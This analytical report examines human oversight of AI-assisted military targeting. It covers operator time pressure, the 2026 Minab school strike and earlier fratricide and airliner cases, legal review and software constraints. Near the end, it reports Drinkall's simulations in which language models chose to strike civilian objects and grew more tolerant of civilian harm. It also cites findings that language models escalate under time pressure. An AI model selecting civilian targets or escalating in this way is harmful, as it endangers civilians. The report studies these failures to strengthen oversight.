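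An operator can notice in twenty seconds that a supposed male militant is a woman, which is a visible conflict, but needs far longer to find out whether a man with a high score is a militant. If he is not, the conflict is fact-dependent, and the operator needs more intelligence about him as well as more time to detect it.

### Too little time per case, or too many cases in a row

Checking 90 targets for 20 seconds each takes half an hour. An officer who handled "dozens" a day could therefore have spent several minutes on each, unless other duties filled the shift or the targets were about to move. The officer said the short check "saved a lot of time". If the time pressure came from superiors who wanted more targets, Amoroso and colleagues would call the shortage of time induced.

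The staffing of the target centre supports the same conclusion. In eight-hour shifts, 300 soldiers would provide 2,400 person-hours a day. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or roughly 450 a day since the war began, which leaves about five person-hours per target. Many of the soldiers must have been doing other work, such as finding new targets, so they spent less time than that on vetting. Even if the average was generous, they could have reviewed some targets very hastily.

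Operators who have too little time per case stop before the check is complete, and are as likely to miss a conflict at the start of a shift as at the end. Even with enough time for each case, operators who review too many in a row may pay less attention as the shift goes on. RUSI's analysis suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue all contributed to the reported haste in Gaza.

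Operators find it harder to stay alert when conflicts are rare. If the hypothetical team of ten shares its 1,000 targets equally across the day, each operator handles about 33 in an eight-hour shift. If 2% of these conflict with the rules and the conflicts are independent, an operator sees no conflicts in about half of shifts (0.98^33 ≈ 0.51).

Operators may miss conflicts with the rules of engagement because they have too little time per case or because they review too many cases. More staff or a slower tempo would help with the first problem, and breaks, rotation and a limit on consecutive reviews would help with the second. A unit can't tell from the average review time which problem it has, but it could plant recommendations known to break the rules early and late in a shift and compare how often operators catch them.

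The experiments with soldiers give little direct evidence about how much time operators have or how haste affects them. Most cadets in the timed aircraft task kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, so a short deadline doesn't always make people defer. But nobody repeated the scored rounds without a time limit, so the results don't isolate the effect of haste. The task also had only ten images, which is too few to cause fatigue.

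Haste may also make the recommendations worse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which large language models were markedly biased towards escalation under time pressure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that haste raises the share of recommendations that conflict with the rules from 2% to 4% and lowers the operator's chance of objecting to one from 80% to 40%. If operators still object needlessly to 5% of the recommendations that follow the rules, the share of approved strikes that conflict with them rises about sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.6%.

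### Can faster software free time for judgment?

Supporters of these systems reply that software does the slow clerical work, leaving people more time to think. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video message quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that before these technologies, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS describes analysts consulting several disconnected systems, and even printouts from terminals in different places. Probasco adds that the manual process leaves many chances for error. An operator who no longer has to copy coordinates between systems could use that time to check the ROE.

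How much time this frees depends on how many more targets the force then takes on. Cukor's percentages come from an interview remark rather than a measurement, so this calculation is rough. Suppose a batch of targets used to take 100 person-hours, 97 for gathering data and 3 for analysis, and software now removes 90% of the gathering. If the number of targets stays the same, the staff have 90.3 hours for analysis, about 30 times as many as before. If they take on ten times as many targets, they have 10 hours per batch. Gathering takes 9.7 of those, which leaves 0.3 for analysis, a tenth of the original time.

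More generally, let k be the number of targets each person now handles compared with before, and r the share of the gathering work that remains. Analysis time per target rises only if:

100/k − 97r > 3

If each person handles ten times as many targets, software has to remove about 93% of the gathering work to keep the analysis time per target the same. Above about 33 times as many targets, the analysis time per target falls even if gathering takes no time.

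If the two cells handled similar numbers of targets, the Scarlet Dragon result implies a hundredfold increase in targets handled per person, which is well past that point. If the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell had spent 3% of their time on analysis, that would have equalled 60 people analysing full time, which a cell of 20 cannot match even if it does nothing else. Software could take over part of the analysis too, but the staff would then have to check its conclusions, and the War on the Rocks article warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

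Faster processing can also replace a slower but more accurate check. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for the bombing of about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software estimated how many people remained in the district by counting phones connected to a nearby tower, then compared this with the number who normally lived there. A building with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less was marked green and could go to a commander for a decision. The method did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. The soldier said that without AI the military might have called people to see if they were home, which would have taken far longer but been more accurate. If a building marked green was actually full, the commander would face a fact-dependent conflict that the slower method might have revealed.

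The supporters' argument holds only if a force keeps enough of the staff whose data work the software replaces and lets the number of targets grow more slowly than the time saved. It would also need more legal advisers as legal questions increased. Commanders would have to protect the freed time by limiting how many recommendations each operator reviews per shift and accepting that some targets will escape. That is a difficult order to give in a war where a missed target may fire on their own troops. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

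Operators would also have to spend the extra time on the right things. In version 2 of the vehicle example, an operator who doesn't suspect that the rules have changed could study the imagery for another hour and miss the conflict, but would find it by spending two minutes on the overnight message. In version 3, the operator may have to hold the strike until new information about the building arrives, no matter how much time the software has saved.

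## What do past strikes and shoot-downs show?

In February 2026, US missiles hit an Iranian school that a military database still listed as a naval facility, much like the school in version 3 of the vehicle example. US forces also attacked a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, a British and an American aircraft in 2003, and an Iranian airliner in 1988. Official inquiries described the three older cases in detail, while most of what the public knows about the school strike comes from unnamed officials. The four cases show how a check can fail but not how often, because all of them are known disasters and nobody publishes a list of the strikes that an operator rightly stopped.

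### Minab, 2026: a school listed as a naval facility

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's military. According to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it became a school more than a decade ago, fenced off from the base but within the same walled compound.

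Bloomberg published the fullest account of the US military's unpublished investigation in September, after speaking to more than two dozen current and former officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* notes that all of them were anonymous. Earlier reports about the targeting process also rely mostly on unnamed people.

In 2019, an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at one site and noted them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database that US staff use to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody updated its entry. Bloomberg reported these details in June, citing interviews with people familiar with the investigation, and the Los Angeles Times also ran the story as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced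 in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, and the replacement is years behind schedule. Bloomberg also reviewed non-public US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, under which MIDB is still the national database for target lists and no-strike lists.

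Checking a target against a second list is a weaker safeguard when both lists rely on the same record, even if they are maintained separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that each list misrecords 5% of schools. Both would be wrong about the same school 0.25% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but 5% of the time if both took the building's function from a single record. An operator who finds no school on the no-strike list may therefore be reading the original mistake again.

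An operator could not have repaired the database on the day of the strike. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated target entries there, and the most important updates took more than a year. If they updated 3,000 entries a year, checking 1,000 at the same pace would take four months.

The school was easy to recognise in recent images. According to NDTV, builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances separating it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that Reuters found the school also had a website and a tag in a local business listing.

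It is less clear what the targeting staff saw. NDTV, citing The New York Times, reports that their imagery was seven years old and did not show the school. But the walls and play markings were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse to show them. Or it may have shown signs of a school that nobody recognised, in which case the staff lacked attention or time more than information.

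### What staff expected of Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets and that cuts to civilian-protection staff also contributed to the error. They said some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

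Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A source in the article said the company has since built tools to re-check the intelligence behind targets.

The officials and Palantir could both be right, because software can work as its supplier intended while its users rely on a check it does not perform. If that happened here, the absence of a warning would have reassured staff without giving them any information, because Maven would have shown no warning whether or not the building was really naval.

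It is uncertain whether AI helped choose the school. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, a preliminary military inquiry attributed the error to outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and officials thought an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to have caused it. Middle East Eye, citing The New York Times, reports that Central Command officers created the coordinates from the agency's outdated data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that the school was one of them.

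The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* likewise cautions that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Most plausibly, people left an error in the database, and neither the staff nor the software caught it.

A further human check may have been available. Under US doctrine, a commander can order target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The reviewers look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what the target is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this before the first day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command used this process. Reviewers might have missed the 2019 remark, which was stored in an unconnected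 tool, but a recent image should have led them to question the target.

The cuts to civilian-protection staff have also become a political issue. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes an impeachment resolution that accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of dismantling the department's civilian-harm mitigation infrastructure and removing its most senior military lawyers. More civilian-protection staff could have caught the error if they had had recent imagery and time to examine it, but more lawyers working from the same file would probably have missed it.

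### How many people died, and what the inquiries found

The death counts differ mostly in the number of adults. Iranian state media initially reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). In early April, Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, which DeCamp breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. In September, it reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

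A UN fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* attributes these figures to Iranian officials, so they do not independently confirm the prosecutor's count.

Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile that missed a neighbouring target. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the building. The mission found that US personnel were reckless, because they struck while "aware of a substantial risk of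 striking a civilian object", but it did not find that they knew the building was a school.

The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The officials Bloomberg cited emphasised the building's outdated classification. Both accounts could be true if the classification made the building a possible target and the intelligence about the commander made it a priority. On either account, the attackers had failed to establish that the building was full of children.

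US officials have disputed parts of this account. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active" Guard cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school itself. The principle of distinction applies to each object separately, so an active base next door would not make the school a lawful target. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was to blame and that it might never be possible to determine fault.

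The military investigators submitted their report in April. In October, unnamed sources said Pentagon leaders intended to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. CNN had reported in July that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

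### Why knowing the rules would not have been enough

According to the officials' account, the strike was a fact-dependent conflict for anyone who approved it from the target file. Every soldier knows that schools are protected, so to reject the strike they needed only to know that the building was a school, not any special knowledge of the ROE. But its entry described it as a Guard facility. The legal blog Völkerrechtsblog similarly argues that, if the force used Maven for this strike, verification failed when the object was classified, because the data were false.

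Middle East Eye reported that missiles hit the school and nearby Iranian naval targets at the same time. An operator who relied on the database would have seen all of these buildings classified as military, and would have had no more reason to object to striking the school than to striking the others.

Knowing the rules can help if a rule concerns the quality of the information. If the ROE had required imagery less than six months old and the screen had shown the image's date, an operator who knew the rule would have stopped the strike without knowing about the school. The conflict with that rule would have been rule-dependent. The ROE for this campaign are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included a similar rule.

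The force as a whole also had access to the missing fact. One of its analysts had noticed the changes, and anyone could have found the school's website. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the UN mission's finding concerns the whole force's failure to do so. The force had years to correct the error, but the operator at the end of the process may have had little chance of detecting it.

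### Kunduz, 2015: a hospital on the no-strike list

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack killed 42 people by MSF's count and involved no AI. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the US investigation's main findings to reporters that November. US Central Command released a redacted version of the investigation report in April 2016.

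The crew took off 69 minutes early to support ground troops, without a normal briefing and without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. During the flight, an electronic failure left them unable to send video or exchange electronic messages.

The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building that Taliban fighters had reportedly seized, several hundred metres from the hospital. The crew entered the correct coordinates. But the aircraft had moved well outside its usual orbit because the crew believed someone had fired a missile at it. From there, its targeting system pointed at an open field. The crew looked for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its orbit, the system pointed at the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

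About a minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes after the firing began. The firing lasted about 29 minutes, and headquarters realised the mistake only after the attack had ended.

For the crew this was a fact-dependent conflict, because they did not know the building was a hospital. Their headquarters had both the coordinates and the list, and everyone there knew that hospitals are protected. The staff needed time to check the coordinates against the list, and a procedure that required someone to do it. Simple software does this check well if the list is correct.

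The report also concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the ROE and the law of armed conflict. According to Campbell, neither those who requested the strike nor those who carried it out had taken appropriate steps to verify that the building was a legitimate target, and the crew had seen no hostile activity there. A crew that applied the rules strictly might therefore have held fire even while mistaken about which building it was.

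A finding of non-compliance does not show whether people did not know a rule or knew it and misapplied it. Retraining in the ROE would help more in the first case, but it would not have put the missing no-strike list on the aircraft. At Kunduz, soldiers misread their authority and misidentified a building without any recommendation from a machine, so removing AI from targeting does not remove the problem.

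### Patriot, 2003: an automated classification and a minute to question it

Patriot is a US air-defence system that can classify approaching objects and engage them automatically or with an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its two crew. On 2 April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

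The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado case found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system based this classification on the aircraft's flight path, using criteria that the board considered too broad for the threats in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered an electronic query with a friendly code, was not working. The Patriot crew also lacked some of their communications equipment, so they could not see the wider air picture.

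The crew had about a minute to decide. The board considered them fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising general threats and spent too little time on the particular threats in Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting would have seemed dangerous.

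Better knowledge of the ROE would not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence at what the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which the rules allowed, and the board criticised the rules for giving friendly aircraft too little protection from a wrong classification. The crew needed to know that the aircraft was friendly or, failing that, to understand the system well enough to know how easily its software could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

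The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its 2005 summary says that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had been taught to trust the software. The board called for more operator involvement and control. These findings support Kahn and colleagues' concern that operators may defer to a machine because of their organisation.

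The Defense Science Board also counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, compared with nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot engaged. When attacks are this rare, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms will be false. If software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and correctly identified all nine attacks, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so roughly 31% of its alarms would be false. The error rate is hypothetical, and many of these aircraft never flew near a Patriot, but an operator who knows only that the software is right 99.99% of the time could trust its alarms far too much.

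### USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data and a wrong reading

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which recovered the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system.

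The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Several crew members had told the captain that it was descending, and one had reported a military code. The investigators thought the military code probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment set to the area around the airport after Flight 655 took off. Someone in the control room suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

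Fogarty's report attributes the errors largely to stress, fixation on the task and "scenario fulfillment", in which the crew unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. The captain knew and applied the rules on self-defence, and firing could have complied with them if the aircraft had been the attacking fighter he took it for.

The case is a reason not to assume that a human override makes a system safer. But the official findings do not fully support Kahn and colleagues' view that the crew dismissed a correct identification, because Aegis had the correct altitude and code but had not indicated to the crew that the aircraft was an airliner. The large displays did not show altitude, so staff had to compare successive readings on a smaller screen to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Some of the crew may therefore have misread the data without deciding to distrust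 it.

The value of an override depends on who is usually right when the operator and the software disagree. Suppose software classifies 98% of aircraft correctly and a hurried operator 80%, with independent errors, and every aircraft is either hostile or not. They would disagree on 21.2% of aircraft. The operator would be right on 1.6% of all aircraft and the software on 19.6%. An operator who always overrode the software when they disagreed would therefore improve the decision in only about 8% of those cases.

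An override that stops an attack also has different consequences from one that starts an attack. The Patriot crew could have saved the Tornado by rejecting the classification. The crews at Kunduz and on the Vincennes set aside or misread correct data and fired. A force could require the person and the system to agree before anyone fires, which would keep the human veto without letting a mistaken person overrule correct data. But this would stop some justified shots, and a ship under attack by a real fighter might not survive the delay.

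### Comparing the four failures

None of the four cases clearly shows an operator who had all the facts but missed a conflict because they did not know the current rule. Kunduz comes closest because the inquiry found breaches of the ROE, but the crew also did not know the building was a hospital.

This does not show that rule-dependent conflicts are rare. A strike that breaks an overnight amendment may still hit a lawful military target and harm no civilians. Journalists and UN investigators would have little reason to examine it, and they could not compare it with classified rules. Only the armed force could find such cases, by checking past approvals against the ROE that applied at the time.

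| Case | Missing fact | Missing rule knowledge | Missing time | Correct data misread or set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Yes: the building was a school | No evidence of this; the ROE are secret | Probably, according to unnamed officials | The analyst's remark never reached commanders |
| Kunduz | Yes for the aircrew; headquarters had the no-strike list | Possibly: personnel breached the ROE, through ignorance or misapplication | Yes: headquarters had about a minute before the firing began | Yes: the targeting system eventually pointed at the intended building |
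| Patriot (Tornado) | Yes: the aircraft was friendly | No, but the crew had little training on false alarms | Yes: about a minute | No: the automated classification was wrong |
| Vincennes | No: Aegis had the altitude and the civilian code | No | Yes: less than four minutes | Yes |

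## Can lawyers or software do the check instead?

An armed force can send recommendations to a lawyer who has read the current rules of engagement, or build those rules into the software, instead of relying on the operator to know them. Either approach can account for the overnight amendment in version 2 of the vehicle example, but neither will find the school in version 3 if the lawyer or the software works from the same database as the operator.

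### What a legal adviser does

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on IHL and how to teach it to the troops. It does not mention the ROE or require a lawyer to approve or even see each strike. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The US Defense Department's own directive on the law of war requires commands at all levels to have access to qualified legal advisers during planning and operations.

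In a targeting cell, the legal adviser reads the target file and questions the staff who prepared it. The adviser needs to know what the object does for the enemy, how recent the evidence is, which rule permits the attack and whether a higher commander has reserved the authority to use that rule. If the staff expect harm to civilians, the adviser may ask whether a smaller weapon or a later hour would reduce it. The commander then decides. A US military lawyer has no veto, but a commander who ignores an objection may have to explain why afterwards.

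Many decisions never reach a lawyer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and believed they were defending themselves. Commanders also delegate authority for some strikes to units with no lawyer on shift. Other decisions come so early that nobody thinks of them as legal ones, such as how an analyst classifies a building, or how confident a model must be before it labels something a military vehicle. A lawyer might well object to a 60% threshold, but only if told that the engineers chose it.

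Lawyers can review a target and still miss a factual error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the Minab compound was probably on a target list that US Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Military experts told him that the site would have been removed from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. A lawyer who reads "naval facility" in the file can apply the rules correctly and still approve a strike on a school. Lawyers are more likely to stop such a strike if they always ask for the date of the latest image, even when nothing looks suspicious.

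### Dismissed lawyers and lost specialists

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the judge advocates general of the Army and the Air Force, the most senior lawyers in those services, and asked for nominees for the Navy's post. The Intercept (2026) lists the firings among the Pentagon's cuts to measures that prevent civilian casualties.

Judge advocates general run their services' legal corps and do not normally review individual strikes, so their removal did not by itself take lawyers out of targeting cells. It could still make the lawyers in those cells less willing to object, if they concluded that unwelcome advice would harm their careers. US law forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with military lawyers' independent advice to commanders, but lawyers can become more reluctant to object even if no one interferes.

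In September 2025, Hegseth also approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. That figure does not measure how many advisers the targeting cells lost, because it was a maximum and many military lawyers handle criminal cases or contracts.

More is publicly known about cuts to civilian-harm specialists. They help planners protect civilians, and they track and investigate reports of casualties, but legal advice is not their job. A lawyer is more likely to know about the amendment in version 2, while a specialist who studies the people around a target is more likely to find the school in version 3.

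DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May on a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped funding a data platform and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. An official at one command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

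The inspector general concluded that the department might not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The report recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the policy chief did not agree that a plan was needed, so the recommendation remains unresolved. Some of the problems predate the cuts. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024.

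Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* puts the centre's original staff at roughly 30, out of about 200 people across the department, and adds that Central Command later refilled a few posts. In *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) wrote in August that the program may be partly restored because of the backlash.

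Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian protection work. According to Truthout, service members now use two AI systems, the Maven Smart System and AskSage, to assess the civilian environment. If Maven helps to propose a target and also assesses the civilians around it, the same gap in its data can affect both the proposal and the assessment.

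### Can legal review keep pace?

After three weeks of the war with Iran, the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Suppose a lawyer spends ten minutes on each target and works an eight-hour shift with no other duties. The number of lawyers needed per day is then:

targets × 10 / (8 × 60)

At that rate, 500 targets would require 11 lawyers, and the 1,000 targets of the war's first day would require 21. A large armed force could provide them. But if units reach the 1,000 decisions an hour that the Army hopes for, and each decision needs a ten-minute legal review, 167 lawyers would have to be on duty at any one time.

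Even a small shortage of lawyers causes delays. If each review takes ten minutes, three lawyers can review 18 targets an hour. If 20 arrive every hour, 16 are waiting after eight hours, and the next one waits almost an hour. A strike on a deliberate target can usually wait that long, but a mobile launcher may have moved by then. The unit would then be tempted to shorten each review or to let strikes go ahead without one.

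If lawyers review only a random fifth of the recommendations and recognise 90% of the conflicts in it, they catch 18% of all conflicts. Operators could instead choose which recommendations the lawyers review, but this works only for conflicts that the operators suspect, and the operator in version 2 does not suspect any.

Lawyers can save more time by working earlier in the process. Reviewing 500 files for ten minutes each takes 83 hours, but a lawyer could spend an hour turning the overnight amendment into a rule that the software applies to every strike that day.

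### Rules that software can enforce

A fixed constraint is a rule that software applies in the same way every time. It might block any target on the no-strike list, any strike outside a geographic limit, or any approval from too low a level of command. The amendment in version 2 could become:

hold the strike if d < 300 metres and a < r

Here d is the distance to the nearest listed site, a is the approver's level of command and r is the level the amendment requires. In version 2, d is 180 metres and the operator's level is too low, so the software holds the strike and sends it to the higher commander, even if the operator has not heard of the amendment.

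The same rule misses the red cross in version 1 if no listed site is nearby, because the no-strike list records places and an ambulance moves. A computer-vision model could search images for protective emblems, but it would make statistical errors of its own. In version 3, the school is missing from the list, so the software calculates a distance of several kilometres and allows the strike. This fixed check therefore misses a conflict that any soldier should recognise, though it catches one that an experienced operator could easily miss.

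A limit on how old information can be could help with version 3, and might have helped at Minab. The software could hold any strike on or near a building whose use nobody has confirmed in the past six months.

| Check | Version 1: red cross on the vehicle | Version 2: overnight amendment | Version 3: school recorded as a barracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who has read the amendment and sees the operator's file | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it, unless they question the age of the record |
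| Fixed rule on distance and approval level | Misses it | Catches it, once someone has entered the amendment | Misses it |
| Fixed limit on the age of records | Misses it | Misses it | Holds the strike if the record is too old |

The age limit has to start from the date of the latest evidence about the building, not the date someone last reviewed its record. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without updating its entry, so a limit based on the last review might have allowed the strike.

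Fixed constraints work well for rules about distances, places, times, weapons and levels of approval. Software cannot use them to decide whether civilian harm would be excessive or whether someone has shown hostile intent. It can require an officer to record a judgment on these questions before the strike goes ahead, but no fixed test can show whether that judgment is sound.

Someone also has to enter each rule correctly and on time. If the amendment takes effect at midnight and a technician enters it at six, the software applies the old rule for six hours. A typing error matters more than one operator's lapse because it affects every strike. If the technician types 30 metres instead of 300, the software wrongly passes every strike between those distances. The technician would also have to catch drafting mistakes, such as the mismatched rule numbers in Cole and colleagues' sample reply, and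 ask which rule the commander meant.

The force must also decide what the software does when no rule mentions an action. Under the Sanremo template's strict default, it should hold the strike, except in self-defence. To follow the US tables of supplemental measures, it needs a record of each commander's powers.

AI agents act without a person approving each step. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that limiting which resources an agent can reach does not settle what authority it acts under. They propose software that checks each act against the legal rules in force at that moment and links every agent to an identified person. That would suit version 2, where the missing element is a particular commander's permission, but they list the software's empirical validation among the open questions.

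### When commanders override the warning

A software check that only displays a warning depends on someone acting on it. In its reporting on Minab, CNN found that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old records needed checking, and that commanders set them aside (relayed in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had not updated every record before the war. They had started with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left fixed locations such as the school largely unverified, and one source told CNN that "it was obviously old info".

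According to Straight Arrow News's account of the same report, three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said it directly contributed to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

CNN's account seems to conflict with what officials told Bloomberg, which was that staff relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a different system, or if senior commanders saw them and Maven's users did not. Either way, CNN's account changes what the Minab strike suggests about software checks, because the people who set the alerts aside had a warning that their target information might be wrong, even though they did not know the building was a school.

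An alert is easy to dismiss when it appears on most targets. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 target records are old and 12 of these are wrong, while only one of the 400 recent records is wrong. An old record is then eight times as likely to be wrong as a recent one. Holding every target with an old record would stop 12 of the 13 errors, but it would also delay 588 sound targets. After seeing dozens of alerts on targets that turned out to be sound, a commander may approve the next one without looking, even though the alerts are informative.

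The force could instead make the software hold the strike until a named officer records a reason for overriding the alert. A determined commander could still go ahead, but this would slow them down slightly and leave evidence for investigators. The force could also rank old records by the number of civilians nearby, so that staff recheck a building in a town before a radar in the desert. Ranking only by threat, as the analysts reportedly did, protects the force's own troops but can mean that a school is rechecked last.

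### Language models as legal checkers

Language models can process rules that fixed constraints cannot express. A unit could give one the full ROE, the target file and the overnight messages, and ask whether the strike is permitted. The model might connect a line of amplification on page 40 with a detail on page 3 of the file faster than a lawyer could. But it can answer the same question differently the next time, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

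Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how models choose targets under international humanitarian law (IHL). He had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act as decision-makers in 90 simulated multi-turn crises across three regions. He measured how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and scored each strike by its expected civilian casualties.

All three models chose to strike civilian objects in some of the simulations, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The mean casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a model that behaves acceptably in a short test may become more tolerant of civilian harm in a longer one.

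These results should make armed forces wary of letting an unmodified model propose strikes. They are weaker evidence about models as checkers, because Drinkall asked the models to act, not to review recommendations. A model that chooses a civilian target in a simulated war might still object to the same target if asked whether the law permits it. A test of models as checkers would have to count both correct and needless objections, as a test of operators does.

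The study also measured compliance with IHL rather than with the ROE of a particular mission, so it does not show whether a model would apply an overnight amendment. John and colleagues found weak results on Indian contract law after a reform, which is a reason to doubt that it would. Researchers could test this directly by giving models an invented set of ROE, then amending one rule and withdrawing another.

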